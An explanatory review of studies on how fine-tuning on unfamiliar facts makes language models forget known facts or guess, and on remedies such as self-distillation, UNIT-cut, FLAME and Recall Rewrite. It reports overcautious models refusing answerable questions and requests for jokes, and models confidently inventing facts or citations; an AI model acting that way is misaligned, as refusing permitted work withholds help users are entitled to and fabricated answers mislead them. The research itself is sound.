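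Given this order of events, an easy remedy is to stop training when accuracy peaks on a separate set of questions. With early stopping, removing the Unknown examples from the training set barely changed accuracy, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 epochs, removing them made a large difference. Early stopping is harder when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, since each task may have a different best stopping point.

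The researchers also trained the model on a single category at a time. "Natural mix" in this table means the proportions found in the full dataset.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
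| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The model trained only on Unknown facts gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that the base model had always answered correctly. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown facts, mainly because the model then answered 69.9% of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Training on facts that a model recalls only some of the time seems to help it recall others like them.

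### Three explanations for the damage

These experiments used only one model and did not show why it lost facts it had known. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) sets out three explanations and what each predicts.

The behavioural explanation goes back to a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every example, including those it has no basis for answering, so the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know. If this habit causes the damage, all unfamiliar facts should be about equally harmful.

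According to the capacity explanation, a model has limited room for facts, and new ones push out old ones when it is nearly full. If so, the damage should affect all kinds of stored facts and grow with the number of new ones. According to the interference explanation, a model stores similar things in similar ways, so changing its weights to record one fact also disturbs facts that resemble it. In that case, the damage should mostly affect facts similar to the new ones.

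Gekhman and colleagues had favoured the behavioural explanation because the damage spread beyond the kinds of fact in the training set. They found the same pattern on seven other kinds, although accuracy dropped by at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the original kinds. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for instance, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Those facts seem unlikely to interfere with each other, whereas a habit of answering without knowledge could affect any question.

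### A test with invented towns

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the main result on newer models. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. The researchers call this loss factual forgetting, meaning that the model wrongly answers questions it answered correctly before fine-tuning. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% with the Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

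Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions. Leaving out the Unknown facts largely prevented this drop, but training on HighlyKnown facts alone reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 15–17% before training to 4–5%.

To compare the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries various invented places are in. Some of the place names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

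Fine-tuning on a million places with name-like names lowered accuracy on the held-out facts by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. The size of the drop depended on how the places were named, and it made little difference whether the answers were real countries, invented ones or identifiers.

The researchers then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens in each invented name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's hidden states for the new names were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each set.

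| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The results fit the interference explanation well. A simple limit on capacity would not make a million name-like towns so much more harmful than a million identifiers. A general habit of answering does not explain the difference either, because the model practiced answering unfamiliar questions equally in both cases. Capacity could still matter for a model near its limit, since a million town-and-country pairs may be far from filling even a small model.

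### How Bergadena can displace Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of similarity by treating the model as an associative memory, which links each subject to an answer. The hidden state for a subject x serves as a key, written k(x), and each possible answer y has an output direction, u(y). The memory W is the sum, over all stored facts, of the answer's direction multiplied by the subject's key. The model's score for an answer is

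s(y, x) = u(y) · W k(x)

and it gives the answer with the highest score. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece adds a term to W that raises the score for Greece whenever the key is close to Bergadena's. The effect on Milan is

change in s(y, Milan) = η × [u(y) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

Here η is the size of the training step and ū is the average output direction of the answers the model currently expects. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for identical keys and 0 for unrelated ones.

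Suppose the model gives Italy a score of 5 and Greece a score of 4 for Milan, and training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2. If the keys for Milan and Bergadena overlap by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.4 to 5.4, and the model puts Milan in Greece. If the new place is instead an identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by only 0.1, Greece's score rises to 4.2 and the model still answers Italy. For less certain facts, the right answer starts with a smaller lead over the alternatives, which may be why the model lost more of the MaybeKnown facts.

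When the new places are in many different countries, their effects on Milan partly cancel. The remaining effect grows with the square root of S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan. This accounts for the ranking in the table, but the measured similarities do not fit the formula across different scales. For a million identifiers, S would be about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000. For 10,000 recombined names, it would be about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they did less. The overlap that matters must be much smaller for identifiers than their measured similarity. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is more useful for understanding how interference could work than for calculating forgetting.

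### Less attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the cause in a different part of the model, the attention layers. These layers let each token draw on earlier ones, giving each a weight. The weights sum to 1, so a model that puts less weight on the name in a question puts more on the words around it.

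Researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. Before fine-tuning, they taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of these people, reserved half of those 2,000 for testing, and left the other 1,000 people unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four kinds of fact. When the fine-tuning questions about one kind of fact covered only unknown people, average accuracy on that kind fell from 54% to 25%, even though the test asked about people the model had already learned about. The model also gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer.

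The mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts mattered as well as the total number. A few unfamiliar birth years did little harm if the model was also trained on familiar ones, but considerable harm otherwise. This could be partly because removing the familiar examples also removes training in recalling that kind of fact.

To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, Dang and colleagues penalized the model for altering the output of its attention layers. The penalty substantially reduced the damage to the model's answers, both on the affected kind of fact and on real questions from Wikidata. The evidence that attention causes the errors is still incomplete. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and found as much forgetting as when they trained the whole model. Forgetting can therefore occur without any change to the attention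 layers' weights, although attention can still shift when its inputs change.

Dang and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why damage spreads from one kind of question to another, which is that the questions have similar wording. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and tested it on reworded versions. Performance fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, but by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. If so, the spread that Gekhman and colleagues observed need not be a sign of a general habit, because their questions about different kinds of fact were all short and similarly phrased.

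### Ways to prevent forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues found a way for a model to learn new facts while keeping nearly all its old ones. The method, called self-distillation, works as follows:

1. Train the model for one epoch on familiar facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of it.
3. Continue training on familiar and new facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities that the frozen copy gives.

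Held-out accuracy then ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary training. Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse, leaving held-out accuracy at 80–83%. In a separate test with invented towns, preserving the copy's probabilities for its 76 most likely tokens at each point was enough, while preserving them for 76 random tokens did not help. This fits the interference account, in which the main danger is that one plausible answer will overtake another.

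If the developer does not need the model to learn new facts, a simpler remedy is to train only the attention layers. With this method, the small Qwen model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its held-out accuracy stayed at 93%. In the two larger models, training the entire attention layers still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one part of them.

Both remedies also reduced forgetting when the model was fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. On a test of just 229 questions, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points when only the attention layers were trained. Forgetting was a smaller problem here than in the controlled experiments, as ordinary fine-tuning ended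 only 2.6 points below the model before fine-tuning.

Dang and colleagues propose KnownPatch, a remedy that adds familiar facts at the end of training. In their test, these made up 5–20% of all the data, and the model trained only on unknown facts before reaching them. With 20%, its accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same known and unknown facts in random order helped less. KnownPatch also worked for kinds of fact that the late examples did not cover, so it did more than remind the model of particular facts. It also restored the model's attention to the names.

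### What a model says when it has nothing to recall

All these remedies protect facts that a model already knows, but they do not address what it should do when it has nothing to recall. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines that question.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning gives a model a default response to unfamiliar questions. When a training example is familiar, the model can connect the question to the right answer. Otherwise, it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess", meaning the one distribution of answers that, used for every question, gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples. In supervised fine-tuning, this distribution is how often each answer appears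 among those examples.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two different sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. A model that cannot tell which answer is right has an average loss of ln 2 (0.69) on these questions if it gives B and C 50% each, and ln 4 (1.39) if it gives all four letters 25%. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

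The researchers then used TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting wrong answers in 12 attempts by the base model, and fine-tuned on three versions of the data:

- With correct answers to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied that it did not know.
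- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed without regard to familiarity, it declined about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

The last two versions contained the same number of refusals, but in different places. The model learned to decline selectively when the refusals were on questions it could not answer, as in phi-4's training data. The version with correct answers throughout would look best to a human expert, but it taught the model to respond to unfamiliar questions with text that only resembled an answer.

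The study used only one fairly small model, and its test questions came from the same collections as the training examples. A default learned from trivia might not carry over to questions about medicine or to long conversations. But the controlled comparisons give good evidence that the answers attached to unfamiliar examples, and not just the presence of such examples, shape how a model responds to questions at the limits of its knowledge.

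### Forgetting is different from guessing

Factual forgetting and guessing are easy to confuse because both produce false answers. Forgetting means losing a fact the model once knew, as when it used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece. A model is guessing when it names a county for Benedict without ever having learned where Benedict is. Only guessing is directly relevant to whether a model recognizes what it doesn't know, because a model could keep every fact it learned and still answer every question it knows nothing about.

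Early stopping prevented most of the forgetting but none of the guessing. In the run where half the training examples were Unknown, Gekhman and colleagues' early-stopped model reached 43.0% accuracy but answered 100% of the test questions, about a third of which concerned Unknown facts. This is unsurprising, since no training example had shown the model how to decline. Self-distillation may have the same weakness, because it keeps the model close to a copy that was also trained only to answer.

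In the experiment with invented towns, Kaplan and colleagues showed that practice in answering unfamiliar questions is not enough to make a model forget. This result counts against the behavioural explanation of forgetting, but leaves open Schulman's broader claim that such training teaches models to answer without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues measured forgetting only on HighlyKnown facts, where a habit of always answering does no harm because the model has the right answer. They did not test whether a model that had learned a million facts about identifiers had become less willing to say that it did not know something.

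The results of Kang and colleagues support a narrower version of that claim. The habit they found mostly affects answers to unfamiliar questions, so it would not have shown up in a test of HighlyKnown facts. A learned habit might also spread more easily between similar names. If so, training a model to guess about Bergadena could make it more likely to guess about Milan, and part of the effect that Kaplan and colleagues attribute to interference could be behavioural.

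To test whether unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess, researchers could take a model that sometimes declines to answer and train one copy on familiar facts, one on name-like towns and one on random identifiers. They would then ask each copy about real things it has never learned. If unfamiliar facts do teach guessing, the copy trained on identifiers should refuse less often than the copy trained on familiar facts, despite having forgotten almost nothing.

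The closest evidence comes from Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that refused to answer 15% of their 21,036 questions. They taught it new facts with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Facts used in training | Questions refused |
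|---|---|
| None | 3,189 |
| 1 new | 758 |
| 1 new and 1 known | 816 |
| 1 new and 10 known | 0 |
| 10 new | 0 |
| 100 new | 1 |

Training on ten new facts was enough to eliminate the model's refusals. Some of those refusals had been unnecessary. After training on 100 new facts, the model consistently gave correct answers to 185 questions that it had never got right before. It had originally refused about a fifth of these. But it also no longer refused questions it should have refused. Two of the models trained on ten new facts repeatedly gave the same answer, the French town of Alençon, which came up 9,393 times and resembles an extreme form of blind guessing.

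These figures do not show that the unfamiliar facts caused the drop in refusals. Pletenev and colleagues report no refusal count for a model trained only on known facts, and every training example, new or known, paired a question with a direct answer. Adding ten known facts to a single new one removed the remaining refusals, so practice in answering may be enough to stop a model from refusing. If that is the cause, filtering out unfamiliar facts would protect the model's existing knowledge but not its tendency to say when it doesn't know an answer.

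## Expert answers compared with answers the model can support

Most fine-tuning data pairs real requests with full answers that people have written or chosen for their quality. The second premise of the case for "yes" was that such careful answers teach a model to be careful. Developers have good reason to want them, because even a small number can greatly change a model's behaviour.

### What a thousand good answers teach

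*LIMA* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a strong pre-trained model on only 1,000 curated examples gave competitive results on a wide range of prompts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) identifies the model as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and compares it to a student who doesn't realize they know the answer until they see a few good examples. On this view, the examples draw out what the model learned in pre-training and add little to it. *LIMA* also acknowledges that such examples take a lot of effort to write and that an unlucky sample could still produce a weak response.

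A stronger model is a cheaper source of good answers than experts are. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models fine-tuned to imitate commercial ones. The imitations improved in style and instruction following but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who judged the answers had trouble telling the imitations from the originals, despite clear differences in ability. A confident, well-organized style is evidently easier to copy than the knowledge behind it, and readers can mistake that style for knowledge.

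### Why a correct answer can be the wrong target

One of LIMA's training answers states that glial cells migrate in the brain and cites "Klämbt, 2009". Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* that this reference is probably too obscure for the model to have learned in pre-training. A model that doesn't know the paper may learn only what such a citation looks like, and then invent others in the same form.

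In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate training answers make a model more accurate. They had the base version of Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, first from its own knowledge and then with passages from a search tool. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and asked both copies, without the search tool, about 183 other people. They scored the answers with FActScore, which measures the percentage of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports.

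| Source of the training biographies | FActScore of the source | FActScore of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 39.1 | 37.9 |
| The model with a search tool | 55.4 | 35.7 |

The better biographies produced a slightly worse model. A two-point difference on 183 biographies is weak evidence by itself, but preference training produced a much larger difference. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the search-assisted biographies to its own, its FActScore fell to 23.5 and its false claims rose to about 35 per biography. When they instead ranked the model's own biographies by accuracy and trained it to prefer the better ones, its FActScore rose to 41.6. The search-assisted biographies contained many details that the model could not have recalled, so training on them seems to have taught it to supply details without giving it a source for them.

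### Training a model on its own answers

Lin and colleagues built their method, FLAME, on this finding. They took 3,200 requests with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and had a model sort them by whether they called for facts. For requests that did, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", they replaced the human answers with ones the base model wrote after seeing five examples. They kept the human answers for the other requests, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B and had it write biographies.

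| Training answers | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with examples in the prompt) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| All human-written | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Its own for factual requests, human for the rest | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

After training on human answers, the model wrote longer biographies, with about 6 more true claims and 13 more false ones. Training on its own answers to factual requests removed over half of the additional false claims and few of the true ones, and the model followed instructions about as well as before. On another of the team's three factual tests, however, the FLAME model scored no better than the one trained on human answers (54.2 against 54.4).

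Fine-tuning a base model on its own answers, as FLAME does, also has a weakness. Those answers contain made-up claims, and fine-tuning on them trains the model to repeat the errors.

### Removing the claims a model is unsure of

Wu and colleagues keep the expert's answer and remove only the parts that the model finds unfamiliar. Their method, UNIT-cut, estimates how readily the model would have made each claim itself. At each token of the claim, it looks at the tokens the model considers most likely and computes

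certainty = probability of tokens that keep the meaning ÷ probability of tokens that keep or contradict it

Suppose an answer includes the claim that Paris has 2 million people. Where the number appears, the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "2", 0.1 to "two", 0.2 to "3" and 0.2 to "many". The first two keep the meaning, "3" contradicts it, and the formula leaves out "many" because it does neither. The number's certainty is therefore 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the certainties of all its tokens, or 0.25 if every other token has a certainty of 1.

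UNIT-cut labels the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar, and a language model rewrites the answers without those claims. Wu and colleagues chose a quarter for simplicity. The method would remove a quarter of the claims whether the model knew almost everything in the data or very little of it.

The tests of UNIT-cut used LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers in seven fields, including finance and biomedicine. Training Llama 3.1 8B on more of the original answers made it less accurate. The share of true claims in its biographies was 56.5% after training on a tenth of LFRQA and 50.2% after training on all of it. With UNIT-cut, the model trained on all of LFRQA reached 70.5%. UNIT-cut improved accuracy in all 32 comparisons across two models, two tests and various mixtures of data, though by much less for the larger Qwen 2.5 14B.

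The gain in accuracy often came with a loss of detail. GPT-4o, which judged informativeness without considering accuracy, rated the Llama model's answers as less informative in every comparison. The Qwen model's answers became more informative in 11 of 16 comparisons and less informative in the other five. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from giving less detail, since a model that gives only the main facts about a person can leave out the doubtful ones.

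A second version, UNIT-ref, leaves the expert's answer intact and adds a note listing the claims the model is unsure about. Models trained this way learned to write such notes for their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of claims correctly flagged and the share correctly left alone, so that chance is 50%. The models scored 57–72% at flagging claims they were uncertain about but only 50–55% at flagging false claims, so their notes would give readers little help in finding mistakes. Even notes that reported the uncertainty score perfectly, with the best possible cut-off, would rarely have passed 65% at flagging false claims.

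### How Recall Rewrite works

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared these methods under the same conditions and added two of their own. Evidence Rewrite starts from the model's own answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only those with support. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and questions the model about it:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims. It separates those that depend on knowledge from those that rest on the prompt, opinion or plain reasoning, which always stay.
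2. For each claim that depends on knowledge, it writes five questions that make sense on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice, with some randomness.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.
5. A filter decides whether the model knows the claim.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it substitutes a refusal: "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

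The filter's default setting, 2/1/2/1, requires at least 2 questions to each receive at least 1 supporting answer, and allows at most 2 questions to receive 1 or more contradicting answers. Requiring support from 2 questions guards against a question that gives the answer away. Some contradictions are allowed because vague questions can have several correct answers.

One human answer includes the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The model answered five questions about this claim twice each, and every question asked for both the city and the year. For two questions, both answers supported the claim. For each of the other three, one answer supported it and the other named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków or Lublin). The claim easily met the first condition because it had support in all five questions, but it failed the second because three questions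 received a contradicting answer. The rewritten answer therefore left out the date, although the model had given the right year in nine of its ten answers.

In another case, the filter worked as intended. An expert wrote that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The model gave 27% in all ten answers, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Recall Rewrite removed the correct figure because the model could not recall it.

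Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,468 requests from Open Assistant, using the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 3, at a cost of about $44. The filter classified 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims as known and removed the other 8,199, and 302 answers became refusals. The classification is rough, since about 19% of the removed claims had too little support but no contradicting answer. The rewriter also produced unnecessary refusals. It replaced seven answers with refusals even though the filter had removed nothing from them, including the solution to a simple logic puzzle.

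### How much of the improvement is caution

The team fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and gave each resulting model two tests. In WildHalu, the model describes 500 real things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. In the other test, it writes biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages.

| Training answers | WildHalu FActScore | Biography FActScore | Biographies refused | True claims in biographies | Share of claims true |
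|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 74.4 | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 79.4 | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME did not help here. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that what a model writes does not reliably show what it knows. Model size may also matter, because a 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more errors in the answers it writes for its own training than the 70-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues used.

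Recall Rewrite's biography score more than doubled, to 76.4, but this version of FActScore counts each refusal as 100% accurate, so a model that refused every request would score 100. The model's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 points. The 248 biographies it wrote average about 52% and contribute the other 26.

The model trained with Recall Rewrite wrote more accurate biographies partly because it declined to write the hardest ones. Of its claims about the 248 people it did cover, 56% were true. For the model trained on human answers, the share was 49% for those same people and 36% for everyone. About 12 points of the 20-point rise from 36% to 56% came from the choice of people, and about 8 came from better biographies of them.

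Caution of this kind is still valuable if the model declines to write about people it would have got wrong, and it mostly did. The model trained on human answers had written biographies of 248 of the 252 people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined. In 224 of these biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and in only one were at least 70% true. For example, it had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who competed in Eurovision. Overall, the Recall Rewrite model made about 2,000 false claims, compared with about 9,000 for the model trained on human answers, but it also made half as many true ones.

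The choice of which requests to decline was less accurate on WildHalu, where the Recall Rewrite model declined 55. The other model's answers to 8 of these were at least 70% true, including an error-free description of the blood thinner Lovenox. The Recall Rewrite model still invented some details, such as wings on the Pokémon Glaceon, and 15 of the claims in that description were false.

Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, yet it made more than twice as many true claims. A model of this size can therefore refuse about as often and still tell users much more. The comparison does not show which part of Alibaba's training was responsible, because its model went through much more training of several kinds.

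### Questions that have no answer

Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One part contains questions with false premises, another contains questions about invented concepts, and the third replaces nouns in real questions with invented ones. The last two columns in this table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

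| Part of UnknownBench | Training answers | Precision of refusals | Recall of refusals | Answerable questions refused | All questions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Human-written | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% | 73% |
| False premises | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% | 71% |
| Invented concepts | Human-written | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% | 66% |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% | 70% |
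| Replaced nouns | Human-written | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% | 63% |
| Replaced nouns | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% | 66% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more of the impossible questions and about twice as many of the answerable ones. The share of questions it correctly answered or refused changed by no more than 4 points. The method therefore seems mostly to have lowered the model's threshold for refusing, and only slightly improved its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. This may underrate the model, because "answerable" means that somebody can answer the question, and a model with 4 billion parameters will not know all the answers. Some of the refusals counted as errors may have been the right response.

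Other refusals were plainly wrong. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of the refused prompts were creative tasks, including a request for a joke about a tax official. The training data contained refusals to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" because the rewriter judged that too little information remained. The model seems to have learned from these examples to decline requests for jokes.

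### Varying the share of known claims

Recall Rewrite both fits the answers more closely to the model's knowledge and adds 302 refusals, so these comparisons can't show which change caused the improvement. In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, with the same 302 refusals. The three sets of 1,777 ordinary answers were intended to differ only in the share of knowledge-dependent claims that the base model already knew.

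| Known share | Claims per ordinary training answer | Biographies refused | WildHalu requests refused | True claims in biographies | Share of biography claims true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 97 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 45 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 22 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw 302 examples of refusing, but the one whose other answers contained only unknown claims (the 0% condition) declined just 4 of the 500 biographies, the same number as the model trained on the original human answers, which had no added refusals. Refusal examples are evidently not enough when the rest of the data shows the model stating facts it does not know. The 0% condition had 1,777 examples of this, while the 100% condition had none. Results from multiple-choice and trivia questions showed that the placement of refusals matters. This result extends that finding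 to the surrounding answers, since only those changed here and the refusals stayed in place.

Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies also depends heavily on its refusals. When Becker and colleagues applied the default filter but kept only 100 of the refusal examples, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of true claims fell from 56% to 44%. UNIT-cut had about the same share, but it declined hardly any biographies and made many more true claims in total. The refusals work only when combined with answers that fit the model.

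The known-share experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the number of claims per answer varied along with the known share. The difference in the number of claims probably does not explain the result. If training on shorter answers made a model more careful, the 0% model should have been the most careful of the three, but it was the least careful. Keeping only the unknown claims may also have left odd, disjointed answers, which could have affected the model in other ways.

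A more practical gap in the experiment is between 50% and 100% known claims. Raising the share of known claims from zero to half barely changed the share of true claims, so most of the benefit must appear above half. Ordinary Open Assistant answers are in that range, with about 79% of their knowledge-dependent claims known to Qwen. If adding 302 refusals to those answers worked nearly as well, developers could skip the rewriting. The experiment did not test that mixture, or fully known answers without refusals.

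### Familiar material and overconfidence

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*. They found that training a model on material it already knows makes it overconfident, while training it on unfamiliar material improves its calibration.

They sorted the training questions by repeated testing, as in the PaLM experiment, and kept only those the model always answered correctly and those it never did. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six mixtures of the same size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known questions. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and for those they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. Calibration error grew as the share of known questions increased, both on the same kind of question and on others. The pattern held for three other models, and for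 medical questions without answer options.

When training used known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% even for wrong answers. With unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. A likely reason is that when a model trains only on questions it already gets right, its first choice is always correct, so it can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

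Training on the unknown questions may have taught the model that lesson especially well. A model that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in over a hundred attempts. If it never does, it probably has a consistent preference for a wrong option. Training on such questions therefore corrects confident mistakes, rather than adding facts for which the model had no firm answer, such as an obscure birthday. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared without answer options.

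The two studies largely measured different senses of knowing one's limits, so both results could hold for the same model. Wang and colleagues measured calibration and gave their models no option to decline. Becker and colleagues measured refusals and false claims but did not report calibration.

However, Wang and colleagues also found that the model's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after training on known questions than after training on unknown ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77 after training on known questions and 0.85 after training on unknown ones. Rescaling the probabilities would not remove that difference.

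The refusals may explain why the results differ. Recall Rewrite's data included 302 cases in which the model's best guess was not the right response, while the known questions in the other study included none. Training on known facts without refusals may teach a model to answer with confidence. That would also fit the earlier experiment, in which a chat model stopped refusing altogether after training on one new fact and ten known ones.

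Discarding known material does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of it, calibration improved on one set of science questions and got worse on another. They had more success with a method that keeps all the examples. During training, it identifies the questions that the model already finds easy and, in one version, sets the target for the right answer slightly below 100%. Unfamiliar questions keep the usual target. On one set of science questions, this cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 0.112 to 0.025, with accuracy about a point higher.

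## Training a model to decline at the edge of its knowledge

The most direct way to make a model say "I don't know" is to find questions it gets wrong and train it to respond to them that way. Microsoft did this for phi-4, and Recall Rewrite added some refusals while rewriting expert answers. Researchers have studied the method on its own since 2023. It works well on questions like those in the training set, but the model usually also stops answering some questions it could have got right.

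### The labelling procedure

Most versions of the method follow the same steps:

1. Collect a large set of questions with known answers, such as TriviaQA.
2. Have the model answer each question several times, often ten, with some randomness.
3. Grade the answers and record the share that are right.
4. Choose a threshold for that share.
5. If a question reaches the threshold, use one of the model's own correct answers as the example answer. Otherwise, use a refusal.
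6. Fine-tune the same model on these examples.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 9 times in 10, question B 5 times in 10 and question C never. The table shows what would happen if someone asked it each question ten more times, assuming it had learned the labels perfectly and had not otherwise changed.

| Threshold | Questions it answers | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld |
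|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | A, B, C | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | A, B | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 in 10 | A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 in 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The lowest threshold removes ten errors without withholding any right answers. Raising it to 6 in 10 removes five more errors but withholds five right answers, and raising it to 10 in 10 removes the last error but withholds nine more right answers.

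Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of what a model knows. A model that gets a question right 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

### Early versions

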